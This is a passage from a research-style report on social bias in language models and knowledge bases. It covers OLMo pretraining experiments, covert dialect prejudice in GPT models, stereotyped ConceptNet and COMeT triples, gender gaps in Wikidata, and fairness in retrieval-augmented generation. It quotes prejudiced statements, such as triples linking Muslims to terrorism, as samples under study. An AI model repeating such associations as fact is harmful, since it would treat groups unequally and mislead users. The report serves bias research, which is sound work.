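The researchers calculated this difference for every item and correlated it with the model's preference, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no positive correlation at the start of training. From step 2,000, about 0.1 percent of the way through pretraining, the model tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on items whose stereotype was stronger in the training text. The correlation then stayed fairly stable, including through post-training. Pythia, an older model family trained on different text, showed the same early rise.

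### Changing the seed, the sources and the filters

These are still correlations, but small language models take little enough compute that researchers can retrain them on different data. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained one from scratch on 37 novels by women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and found internal features that responded to gender and family relationships. But they did not train a second model on other books, so their experiment cannot show which associations came from these novels. Yahia and colleagues could make that comparison because they used 25 models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data.

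To learn how much scores vary by chance, the researchers first tested ten Pythia models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training text. The overall CrowS-Pairs score ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 percent. For sentence pairs about physical appearance, it ranged from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. That category has only 72 pairs, so the lowest and highest scores differ by 14 pairs.

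The next table shows how the overall scores changed with the data. Dolma, Falcon+CC and DCLM are collections of mostly web text.

| Change to the training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.2% → 56.3% | 61.0% → 60.4% |
| Dolma without Flan, a set of example tasks with answers | 56.2% → 55.3% | 61.0% → 61.4% |
| Falcon+CC, only the 10% rated best by a quality filter | 56.1% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
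| DCLM, only the 10% rated best by the same type of filter | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| DCLM, only 3%, chosen by a filter for educational text | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

Each score has a margin of error of a little over 2 points either way. Removing Reddit made no measurable difference overall. It brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Choosing "high-quality" text raised the CrowS-Pairs score in one collection and lowered it in another.

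Yahia and colleagues conclude that changing the data largely preserves the pattern of bias. The strict educational filter looks like an exception, at least on CrowS-Pairs, where it lowered the score by 7 points, more than the range across the ten seeds. But it lowered the StereoSet score by only 2 points, and there was one model for each dataset, so the result needs repeating before a developer could rely on it.

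### Whether post-training removes the pattern

Yahia and colleagues also argue that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining, because post-training leaves most of it in place. OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs scores hardly changed after pretraining. In a further experiment, the researchers looked for changes inside the models.

In that experiment, the researchers added random noise to the model's representation of the group in a sentence, such as "Italy", which weakened its preference for one version over the other. They then restored the original internal values at one word and one layer at a time, and calculated how much of the preference returned:

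recovered share = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

Each term is the difference between the model's average log probabilities per token for the two versions. If the original difference was 0.10, the noise reduced it to 0.02, and restoring one layer raised it to 0.08, the recovered share would be 75 percent. In three pairs of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly the same layers were responsible for the preference before and after post-training. Copying internal values from a pretrained model into its post-trained version, or the other way round, restored the preference about as well as using the model's own values.

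This is good evidence that post-training left the mechanism in place in these models, though the result is less surprising given how little their weights changed. The typical similarity between the weights before and after post-training was between 0.987 and 0.9999, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Larger models may behave differently, especially if their developers put more effort into post-training. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not examine its internal mechanism.

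The tests' neutral score of 50 percent is not a reliable baseline. An untrained model with random weights preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7 percent of the religion items, probably because of how the software divides the sentences into tokens. The trained model's score of 43.2 percent on those items looks like a preference against stereotypes, although training had moved it 22 points towards them. This matters less for the finding that scores stayed flat after pretraining, because that finding compares the same model at different stages on the same sentences.

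Many of the sentences are also poor tests. For *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), crowdworkers checked samples from both collections and approved 80 percent of the CrowS-Pairs items but only 62 percent of StereoSet's. One StereoSet item treats an Asian chess player as a stereotype and a Hispanic one as its opposite, and it is hard to say which an unbiased model should find more likely. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), which tried to clean up both collections, reports considerable noise in them. According to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), CrowS-Pairs also focuses on American biases, and its short, isolated sentences cannot capture bias that depends on context. Yahia and colleagues used a version of CrowS-Pairs in which other researchers had corrected some of the pairs.

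A more basic limitation is that both tests measure the probability a model assigns to sentences it didn't write. Post-training is mainly meant to change what the model writes, and a model may assign a high probability to an insult without ever producing it. The researchers tried a third test, BBQ, which asks multiple-choice questions, but OLMo 2 1B and 7B tended to choose the same letter whatever the question, so their near-zero scores are weak evidence about bias.

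Studies of what models write have found much larger changes. Thaler and colleagues found that the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 7B wrote about a higher share of women in most occupations. After preference tuning, women were the majority in most occupations, though the fine-tuning and preference data contained more male words than female ones. The correlation between the models' output and the pretraining data also fell to moderate or low. Traditionally male jobs, such as construction and repair work, still had relatively few women.

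Gadhia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from an experiment with Olmo 3. They found that the odds of the model making a worker a woman roughly tripled over post-training. If the pretrained model made half the workers in an occupation women, tripling the odds would raise their share to about 75 percent. In most occupations, except the most male-dominated ones, the final model made a larger share of workers women than in the US labour force. Yet the fine-tuning text associated most of the 15 occupations in the study mainly with men.

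In another test, the prompt stated the worker's gender. Post-training made the content of stories about men considerably more varied at every stage. Stories about women showed a smaller increase after supervised fine-tuning, and after the later stages they were not significantly more varied than the pretrained model's. A developer who only counted men and women in the output would miss this difference.

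In both studies, the pretrained models could continue a text but not follow instructions, so they needed different prompts from the later versions. Part of the shift may therefore come from the wording of the prompts. Even so, post-training can reverse the overall balance between men and women while keeping much of the ranking of occupations from most male to most female, and the claim that it leaves bias largely unchanged seems too strong.

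### Prejudice against a dialect

For race, the effect of post-training depends on whether the test mentions race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The method follows the matched guise technique from psychology, in which listeners judge the same message in two forms of speech.

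The models associated the dialect with more negative adjectives than Americans chose for African Americans in any of the surveys the researchers compared, which go back to 1933. When asked about African Americans directly, the newer models responded with mostly positive adjectives. Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing cannot explain it.

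The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback, to examine the effect of post-training. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those for speakers of the dialect did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less prejudice when a prompt named the group, but more prejudice against the dialect.

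The prejudice also affected decisions. The models judged hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted the defendant in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with standard English. No court would try a case like this, but employers already use software to screen applicants, sometimes including their social media posts.

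Hofmann and colleagues think that developers removed open racism because they knew to look for it. Common datasets for training on human feedback have no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. The feedback process may also add to the problem. Developers often train a separate "reward model" to score a language model's answers, and *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models have biases against African American language. A developer who tests only prompts that mention race will see an improvement and may stop looking, which gives people less reason to trust that a system's faults can be found.

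This study supports Yahia and colleagues' view that post-training leaves learned associations in place, but it also shows a large change in what models express openly. Human feedback may not have been the only difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) made a better-controlled comparison by testing Llama 3 70B with and without alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. It used closely matched pairs of explicit and implicit questions about race and concluded that alignment increases implicit bias by making the model less aware of race.

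Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the dialect test on three post-trained models from 2024, including the very large DeepSeek-V3. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They still rated African American English less favourably, and the gap generally grew when they were given both versions of a tweet together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. In tests on other Llama models, presenting both versions together did not always widen the gap.

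Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse. Differences in the prompts may explain why this seems to contradict the earlier finding that models are more positive when race is mentioned. Hofmann and colleagues asked for opinions about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and still showed the model the tweet. Post-training may teach a model to speak well of a group but not to judge the group's writing fairly.

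Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the prejudice by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score, using the model's original score for the standard English version as the target. This reduced the gap between the scores for several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when the model compared the two versions side by side.

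## ConceptNet: stereotypes recorded as common sense

ConceptNet is a knowledge base of everyday facts, such as that dogs have tails and that people use nets to catch fish. CLIP and OLMo learned from text that people had mostly written for each other, but much of ConceptNet began as sentences that volunteers wrote to teach computers, and some of those volunteers entered prejudices. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counted favourable and unfavourable statements about social groups in ConceptNet and tested two models that had learned from it.

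### From volunteers' sentences to triples

The sentences came from Open Mind Common Sense, a website that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran from 1999 to 2016. It collected the everyday knowledge that even a simple children's story assumes, such as that sick people go to the doctor. Earlier projects had small teams of specialists write such facts in formal logic. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) describes how the website instead asked the public to write them in plain English. In one activity, visitors read that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, then typed in related facts such as "People with colds sneeze". In others, they filled in blanks, such as "A hammer is for ___" or "People want ___". By 2002, about 8,000 people had contributed some 400,000 pieces of knowledge, 4.8 percent of which described properties of people.

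ConceptNet stores such sentences as triples, so "a dog has a tail" becomes (dog, HasA, tail). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million links between words and phrases, and 36 core relations, including UsedFor, CapableOf and Causes. Wiktionary, an online dictionary, supplied 18.1 million of the links, but much of ConceptNet's character comes from the volunteers' sentences and from online games designed to collect common knowledge. Developers have used ConceptNet in software that answers questions and holds conversations.

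A triple cannot include qualifiers such as "some" or "usually". Commonsense knowledge bases contain generalisations such as "birds can fly" but rarely list exceptions such as penguins, as Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Penguins Don't Fly*. Omitting the exceptions does little harm when the subject is birds, but ConceptNet also contains (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing). Another entry, (politician, CapableOf, tell lies), is literally true, since anyone can lie, but it is prejudiced because somebody thought it worth recording about politicians in particular.

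### Overgeneralisation and disparity

Mehrabi and colleagues compiled 329 words, which they call targets, for nationalities and places, religions, genders and professions. Most came from StereoSet, one of the sentence collections used to test OLMo. They found more than 100,000 ConceptNet triples containing these words and turned each triple into a sentence. They then hid the target word so that a classifier would assess only the rest of the sentence.

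Two programs labelled every sentence as positive, negative or neutral. The first, VADER, uses rules and a list of emotionally charged words to measure sentiment, the general emotional tone of a text. The second measures regard, which is how favourably a text presents a particular person or group. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced this measure in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* because tone can be misleading. A sentence about someone "known for his kindness" who "had died alone" has negative sentiment but shows positive regard. Two sentiment programs gave a neutral rating to a sentence about someone working as a pimp for 15 years.

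Mehrabi and colleagues use "overgeneralisation" to mean attributing a good or bad quality to a whole group. They measure the negative kind, which they call prejudice, for a target t as

O⁻(t) = (negative statements about t) / (all statements about t) × 100

If 6 out of 40 statements about a group are negative, the group's negative score is 15. The positive score, called favouritism, is calculated the same way.

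The second harm they measure is disparity, or how much the targets differ from each other. They calculate it as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If one group scores 15 and another scores 2, the mean is 8.5 and the variance is 6.5² = 42.25. They also calculate the variance in the number of statements about each target, since a knowledge base can contain too few statements about a group as well as insulting ones (Wikidata and Wikipedia have similar gaps). The table gives standard deviations, the square roots of the variances, because they are easier to read.

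| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with positive or negative sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Statements with positive or negative regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Standard deviation of the number of statements per target | 376 | 488 |
| Standard deviation of the negative regard score | 3.0 points | 15.4 points |

The highest negative regard score for any target was about 17 percent in ConceptNet and 100 percent in GenericsKB, the other knowledge base. A target with few statements can easily reach 100 percent, since two sentences are enough if both are negative. The number of statements per target ranged from none to thousands in both knowledge bases.

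GenericsKB consists mainly of sentences from the web, and its high percentages partly reflect how those sentences were selected. Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020), in *GenericsKB*, wanted general statements such as "Tigers are striped". They started with 1.7 billion sentences and applied 27 rules, two of which rejected any sentence containing a negation or a word such as "would" or "could". These two rules would remove "Lawyers are not dishonest" and "Lawyers could be dishonest" but keep "Lawyers are dishonest". They then used a classifier to select useful, general truths, trained on the judgments of crowdworkers who were told to reject subjective statements. The classifier still accepted a sentence calling lawyers a "registered menace to society".

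Most of ConceptNet comes from a dictionary, and links between related words are nearly always neutral. These links lower the overall percentage without removing any of the volunteers' insults, so the lower figure for ConceptNet does not show that its volunteers were less prejudiced than people who write web pages.

### How far to trust the labels

Mehrabi and colleagues had crowdworkers label about 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB. On ConceptNet, the workers agreed with the sentiment program 83 percent of the time and with the regard program 75 percent of the time. On GenericsKB, the figures were 70 and 61 percent.

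These figures make the programs look better at finding prejudice than they are, because the programs can score well by recognising neutral statements. When the regard program called a ConceptNet statement prejudiced, people agreed only 34 percent of the time, though it did find 70 percent of the statements that people considered prejudiced. The sentiment program was right more often, 53 percent of the time, but found only 26 percent of them. Dividing the share found by the share correct shows how many statements each program flagged for every one that people did:

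- Regard: 0.698 / 0.342 ≈ 2.0
- Sentiment: 0.264 / 0.531 ≈ 0.5

In this sample, one program flagged about twice as much prejudice as people did, and the other about half as much. The crowdworkers also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.38 on ConceptNet. The figures of 3.4 and 4.5 percent are therefore rough estimates. The gap between ConceptNet and GenericsKB is more reliable, because it appears in both programs' results even though they tend to err in opposite directions.

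Some of the false alarms seem to come from dictionary entries. Mehrabi and colleagues describe "British" as an extreme case of overgeneralisation, but the phrases labelled negative for it include "actual bodily harm", "accident and emergency" and "blind man's buff". These look like definitions of British expressions, not claims about British people. The negative phrases for "female" include "cervical cancer" as well as real insults.

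The programs can also miss stereotypes, and this error is harder to see in the numbers. The triple "a nurse is a woman" contains no praise or blame, so both programs would probably call it neutral. The study therefore measures how favourably ConceptNet describes groups, which covers only some stereotypes.

The regard program was also used on text unlike its training data. Sheng and colleagues trained it on only 212 sentences, which language models had generated from openings such as "XYZ worked as", and it was 78 to 79 percent accurate on similar sentences. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) warns that both such a classifier and human ratings of regard may be biased. The choice of measure can also change the result. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022), sentiment, regard and toxicity led to different conclusions about whether the same GPT-2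 text was biased against women.

Researchers still use both programs, now alongside newer tools. *AccessEval* (2025), a test for disability bias, adds a language model that judges the quality of each response. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared sentiment ratings from ten language models with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. For individual sentences, the models' ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.37 points on average, and VADER's differed by more. Someone repeating the ConceptNet study today could therefore get better sentiment labels, but would still need a separate test for stereotypes that are neither flattering nor insulting.

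### What COMeT learned

COMeT is a language model that writes new entries for a knowledge base. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built one version by fine-tuning GPT, an early OpenAI language model, on 100,000 triples from the volunteers' part of ConceptNet. Given a subject and a relation, the model writes the object. For example, from "take a nap" and Causes, it should write something like "have energy". On test questions, 59 percent of its triples were not in its training data, and people rated 92 percent as correct.

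Mehrabi and colleagues used COMeT to generate ten completions for every target with each of 34 relations. The roughly 112,000 resulting statements included (muslim, Causes, terrorism), (mexican, Causes, poverty) and (economist, HasProperty, sexist). A developer who used COMeT to expand a knowledge base could add these as facts. If software relied on them, people would no longer trust it to treat groups alike.

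The two programs classified 37 percent of COMeT's statements as positive or negative in sentiment and 22 percent as positive or negative in regard, compared with 3 to 5 percent in ConceptNet. This gap is not a fair measure of bias amplification, because COMeT did not train on the dictionary links that make ConceptNet so neutral overall. ConceptNet's volunteers could also choose what to write about, and few would think of listing ten things that Mexicans cause, whereas COMeT had to produce such a list for every group.

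Some of the stereotypes may also have come from GPT's pretraining. The only fact about mangoes in COMeT's training triples was that people use them for salsa, yet COMeT correctly wrote that a mango is a fruit. A version without pretraining wrote that a mango is a spice. If the model learned about mangoes from pretraining, it could also have learned to associate Muslims with terrorism that way.

The second model Mehrabi and colleagues tested, a story generator, has the same problem. Its developers had built it by further training GPT-2 on sentences made from ConceptNet and from ATOMIC, a knowledge base about everyday events. Mehrabi and colleagues gave it about 3,000 opening sentences. When the opening said that people were discussing Hindus, the narrator tried to convince people that Hinduism was wrong. An opening about people from Germany led to a story about how skilled they were. For some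 religious targets, up to 60 percent of the output was negative. The researchers did not run the same prompts on GPT-2 without the extra training, so their results cannot show how much of this came from ConceptNet.

### Filtering the triples

To reduce the bias, Mehrabi and colleagues removed from COMeT's training data every triple that either program had labelled positive or negative, and retrained the model. Crowdworkers then judged whether about 1,000 statements from each version were neutral towards the group and whether they were valid common sense, which the study calls quality.

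| Targets | Neutral, original | Neutral, filtered | Quality, original | Quality, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7% | 60.2% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Religion | 43.5% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Gender | 56.4% | 58.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Profession | 57.0% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| All | 55.8% | 60.5% | 55.8% | 49.9% |

The filter made COMeT's statements somewhat more neutral, but about 40 percent were still favourable or unfavourable. The improvement was even smaller by the two programs' ratings, although the programs had selected the triples to remove. Neutral sentiment rose from 62.6 to 63.2 percent and neutral regard from 78.2 to 78.6 percent. So most of the praise and blame in COMeT's output did not depend on the removed triples. What remained most likely came from GPT's pretraining and from prejudiced triples that the programs missed. Differences between groups did not always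 shrink either. For religious targets, the variance in neutral sentiment rose from 69 to 104.

Quality may well have fallen because the filter could not distinguish prejudice from harmless or useful knowledge. It removed positive statements as well as negative ones, so it probably removed triples recording that doctors save lives or that singing makes you feel good.

The results for the different categories do not fit this explanation very well. In ConceptNet as a whole, the programs labelled 9 to 13 percent of the statements about professions as positive or negative, but only about 2 percent of those about nationalities and places. If the model got worse mainly because it lost facts about the groups themselves, the quality of its statements about professions should have fallen most. It stayed the same, while the quality of statements about origin fell by 11 points. Mehrabi and colleagues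 did not investigate the reason and report only one trained model of each kind, so some of the difference may be chance.

The quality score is also hard to interpret for statements about groups. Many of the questions have no sensible answer, which may be why people accepted only 56 percent of the original model's statements here but 92 percent in COMeT's ordinary test. A rater who believes that Mexicans cause poverty would also mark that triple as valid common sense, so some of the drop in the score may come from the model producing fewer prejudiced statements.

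A narrower filter might have fewer drawbacks. Because anyone can read a triple, reviewers could check only the triples about people and delete the ones they judged harmful. That would reduce the bias in ConceptNet, but it could not remove bias that GPT had learned before it was trained on any triples.

### When language models write the common sense

Researchers have since used language models in place of the volunteers. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write 6.46 million triples in the style of ATOMIC by giving it human-written examples to continue. This cost about $6,000, compared with their estimate of $40,000 for a human-written set about a tenth the size. They also trained a second model, the "critic", on human judgements to discard incorrect triples. With this filtering, the machine-written collection surpassed the human-written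 one in accuracy as well as in size and diversity.

A critic that screens for correctness will not necessarily remove stereotypes, because it learns from people who may consider a stereotype correct. Bias may also be harder to find in this collection than in ConceptNet. The collection's triples describe events involving an anonymous "X", for example that someone who takes care of a monkey seems kind. Nearly 900,000 of them record how other people see X. Searching for words such as "Muslim" or "lawyer" would probably miss most of these judgements, so an auditor would have to change who X is and check whether a model trained on the triples produces different judgements of the same behaviour.

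*Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the quality and diversity of CommonSyn, a more recent commonsense dataset written by language models, but leaves a systematic study of social bias for later. The paper acknowledges that language models have social biases and urges users to filter the data as needed. Until such a study appears, developers who use CommonSyn will have to check it for bias themselves.

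## Wikidata and Wikipedia: people missing from reference sources

Wikidata is a free knowledge base, edited by volunteers, that stores structured data for Wikipedia, such as birth dates and occupations, as triples. Its bias consists mainly of missing people and facts, so it is harder to see than ConceptNet's stereotypes, which a reviewer can find and delete. If an AI system relies on Wikidata or Wikipedia, people who ask it about a poorly covered group may get worse answers, which damages trust that the system is accurate for everyone.

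### An audit of 6.5 million people

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) analysed the entries for 6,505,428 people as of 6 August 2026. The table compares them with the benchmarks Kronk chose.

| Property | People with usable data | Finding among them | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80.3% | 28.7% women | 50% |
| Citizenship | 38.3% | About 53% of statements name a country in Western Europe or North America | 14% of world population |
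| Birthplace | 28.3% | 2.5% rural | 27.4% |
| Ethnicity | 1.2% | Too sparse to compare | None |
| Sexual orientation | 0.2% | 75.5% not heterosexual | About 12% in surveys |

The citizenship figure is a share of statements, not of people. People with at least one statement have about two on average, so some are counted more than once.

The rural figure is probably too low. Another 508,270 people have a birthplace that Kronk could not classify, often because its entry had no coordinates, and villages probably lack coordinates more often than cities do. But even if all of those birthplaces were rural, the share would rise only to 23.6 percent.

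Language coverage is also uneven. Every person in the audit has a name label in English, but only 18.2 percent have one in Hindi and 5.1 percent in Swahili. Just 1.8 percent have a short description in Swahili.

### Missing at random and not at random

Whether a developer can correct for missing facts depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- Missing completely at random: P(missing | value, other data) = P(missing)
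- Missing at random: P(missing | value, other data) = P(missing | other data)
- Missing not at random: the probability depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for the other data

Suppose that a knowledge base covers 1,000 famous people, of whom 800 are European, and 1,000 obscure people, of whom 400 are European. Editors have entered a citizenship for 90 percent of the famous people and 30 percent of the obscure ones, whatever their nationality. Of the 1,200 people with a citizenship, 840 are European, or 70 percent, although the true share is 60 percent. These data are missing at random, because fame explains the gaps and the developer can see who is famous. Counting each obscure person three times corrects the error:

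(720 + 3 × 120) / (900 + 3 × 300) = 60%

If editors instead entered citizenship more often for Europeans than for equally famous Africans, the data would be missing not at random. The same weights would then leave an error that no one could detect from the knowledge base alone, and a model trained on the data would learn the wrong proportions.

Kronk's tests ruled out the possibility that data were missing completely at random for any of the properties examined. To choose between the other two cases, missing at random and missing not at random, Kronk took a random sample of 200,000 people and tried to predict which facts were missing, using details such as gender, birth year and the number of Wikipedia articles about the person. Gender, citizenship, birthplace, language and occupation appeared to be missing at random, while ethnicity and sexual orientation did not. Kronk acknowledges that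 such a test cannot prove either case, because proof would require the missing values.

Editors rarely record a person's sexual orientation when the person is heterosexual, so a model could get the proportions badly wrong. If it learned only from the stated values, it would estimate that three-quarters of people are not heterosexual, and if it treated every blank as "heterosexual", that estimate would fall below 0.2 percent. Filling in the blanks would often violate people's privacy, so a developer may do better to leave this property out.

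These tests cover only people who already have a Wikidata entry. They don't count a village doctor whom nobody has added, and an auditor can detect such gaps only by comparing Wikidata with an outside source.

### Choosing a benchmark

*Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (2021) defines bias as the difference between a group's share of Wikidata and its share of a representative external source. The measured bias therefore depends on the source. Kronk mostly used present-day population figures, which are a poor match for a record that includes people from many centuries. Europe had a much larger share of the world's population in 1900 than it has now, so using today's figures exaggerates how over-represented Europeans are among historical people.

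The 50 percent benchmark for women has a similar problem. Almost none of the Catholic priests in Wikidata are women, but the Catholic Church ordains only men, so this is not a gap in the record. The birthplace benchmark, by contrast, probably understates how many people born in the countryside are missing. Most people lived there until recently, so 27.4 percent is too low for earlier generations. Kronk's maps show settlements at a single point in time, so a philosopher born in a village that has since become a suburb counts as urban.

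A fairer test would compare people of the same period and occupation. For example, women make up 11.2 percent of the physicists in Wikidata, and an auditor could compare their share among physicists born in each decade with university records from the time. Even a perfect match would show only that Wikidata reflects who could become a well-known physicist, which social bias may have affected.

### History, published sources and editors

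A group can become underrepresented in Wikidata at three stages. Its members may have had fewer chances to do something notable, journalists and historians may have written less about those who did, and editors may have added fewer of those who received coverage. These effects multiply. Suppose that women were half as likely as men to hold a notable position, notable women were 90 percent as likely as notable men to receive coverage, and editors were 80 percent as likely to add the women who did. There would then be 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 women for every man, and women would make up 26 percent of the entries. If editors added covered women and men at the same rate, women would still make up only 31 percent.

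Kronk's audit cannot separate the three effects. One way to isolate the editors' effect is to start from a complete list of people who held the same office. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, describes an analysis that found no significant difference in how Wikidata covered the family relations of male and female members of the European Parliament. The review also cites research in which Wikidata reflected "real-world gender diversity" while Wikipedia amplified the bias. If that research is right, history alone cannot explain Wikipedia's gap.

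Published sources probably explain part of the rest. Wikipedia's rules favour secondary sources over original research, so even a careful editor struggles to write about someone newspapers and books have not covered. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that the people who write the cited sources often come from the same groups as Wikipedia's editors, who are disproportionately Western, young, white and male.

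Comparing audits over time gives some idea of how much editors can change Wikidata's gender balance. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) found that women made up 15.6 percent of the 2.29 million people in Wikidata with a known gender. By August 2026, they made up 28.7 percent of 5.22 million. If the two counts are comparable, women account for about 39 percent of the net increase. Most of the history that Wikidata covers predates 2015, so much of the rise in women's share must come from editors' choices about whom to add. They may have added more women from earlier periods, more people from recent decades, or both.

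Some oddities in the data also seem to come from how it was edited rather than from history. Czech accounts for 7.4 percent of the entries for languages that people speak or write, though only about 0.15 percent of the world's population speaks it. A bulk import from a Czech catalogue could have caused this, but Kronk does not investigate the reason.

### How the gaps reach answers

A model can absorb these gaps in pretraining, although the evidence for this route is indirect. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked six language models questions that either a man or a woman could correctly answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" They scored the answers with

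b = (share about women) − (share about men)

A score of −1 means that every answer was a man, and 0 means an even balance. Without documents to consult, the models scored between −0.51 and −0.67, or roughly three to five men for every woman. Models trained on text that covers more men than women would be expected to skew this way, but the experiment cannot show how much of the skew came from Wikipedia.

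The second route, retrieval, is easier to test because researchers can change the documents without changing the model. In a typical system, a small model called an embedder turns the question and every document into vectors, and the software selects the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. A reranker may then reorder them before the language model reads the first few.

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) built a collection from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of historical figures. They wrote 220 questions about 55 occupations, and each question had one man and one woman as possible answers. For example, a model had to name a philosopher whose work had an impact, choosing between Plato and Susanne Langer. Both answers were acceptable, so a balanced system should choose men and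 women about equally often.

The collection had a score of −0.49, equivalent to about three men for every woman. The embedder's top-ranked document was about a man even more often, with a score of −0.80. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.07 without retrieval, close to balanced, and −0.80 when given that one document. In this case, the search step amplified the skew in the biographies, and the model's answers reproduced the amplified skew in full.

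The models were instructed to choose "based on the context", which partly explains why they followed the document. A chatbot with less restrictive instructions might rely less on a single biography. Retrieval also made models refuse less often. Mistral 7B refused every question without documents but less than 1 percent with one. Its score without retrieval was therefore 0, which shows why a refusal should not count as a fair answer.

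Retrieval from Wikipedia can shift a model's answers towards women. In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B the names of a man and a woman and asked which was relevant to a topic. When both were relevant, the gender gap stayed within about 2.5 percentage points for every method. When neither was relevant, ordinary retrieval reduced the share of correct "neither" answers from 52 to 22 percent. Where the model chose one of the two, it favoured women by 58 to 42 with retrieval, compared with 53 to 47 without it. The most accurate retrieval methods were generally not the fairest.

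### Does clean text make retrieval fair?

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing biased documents solves the problem. They used two Llama models and two versions of GPT-4o on three tasks: predicting whether students had high or low reading scores, answering BBQ's multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and continuing conversations. For each task, they built six document collections in which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the examples were unfair. In the reading task, the fully unfair collection gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one. The models read the five most relevant examples before answering.

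A collection with 20 percent unfair examples was enough to produce biased answers, and fairness generally fell further as the percentage rose. Removing the unfair examples about race or gender did not always keep answers about those groups fair, because unfair examples about other characteristics, such as nationality, could still affect them. Even collections with no unfair examples made the models less fair in many categories. With these collections, fairness fell consistently for age, gender and socioeconomic status in GPT-4o and its smaller version. The models answered "I do not know" less often when given documents, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the documents made them more confident.

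The design may exaggerate this last effect. Many BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so "unknown" is correct. The "fair" documents came from versions of the questions that do have a definite answer. A model that read five of these might copy the pattern and name someone, even though the documents contained no prejudice. Ordinary web pages would not resemble the test so closely.

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used more ordinary documents and found the opposite. They tested Llama 3 8B on sentences from StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, adding five retrieved passages from either Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages. The average bias score, where higher is worse, fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web pages. Scores fell in nine of ten categories, all except socioeconomic status. But when the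 model also had to reason step by step, retrieval raised the average score from 2.77 to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with web pages. Each experiment ran only once, so small differences between categories may be due to chance.

Parihar and Cheng think varied passages dilute the model's stereotypes. Long passages mostly unrelated to a test sentence could also weaken any preference between two words, which would lower the score without making the model fairer on questions the passages answer. This would explain why their result differs from that of Hu and colleagues, whose documents closely matched the questions.

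The content of the retrieved documents affects bias. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), one measure of gender bias on Chinese questions rose from 9.0 without retrieval to 31.8 with stereotyped documents, and fell to −8.3 with documents that contradicted the stereotypes. The share of stereotyped documents is not enough to predict the result, because the search method that returned the smallest share, 46 percent, produced the most bias in several models. Model size may also matter, since *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that retrieval often made small models, of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, less fair.

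### Changing what the model reads

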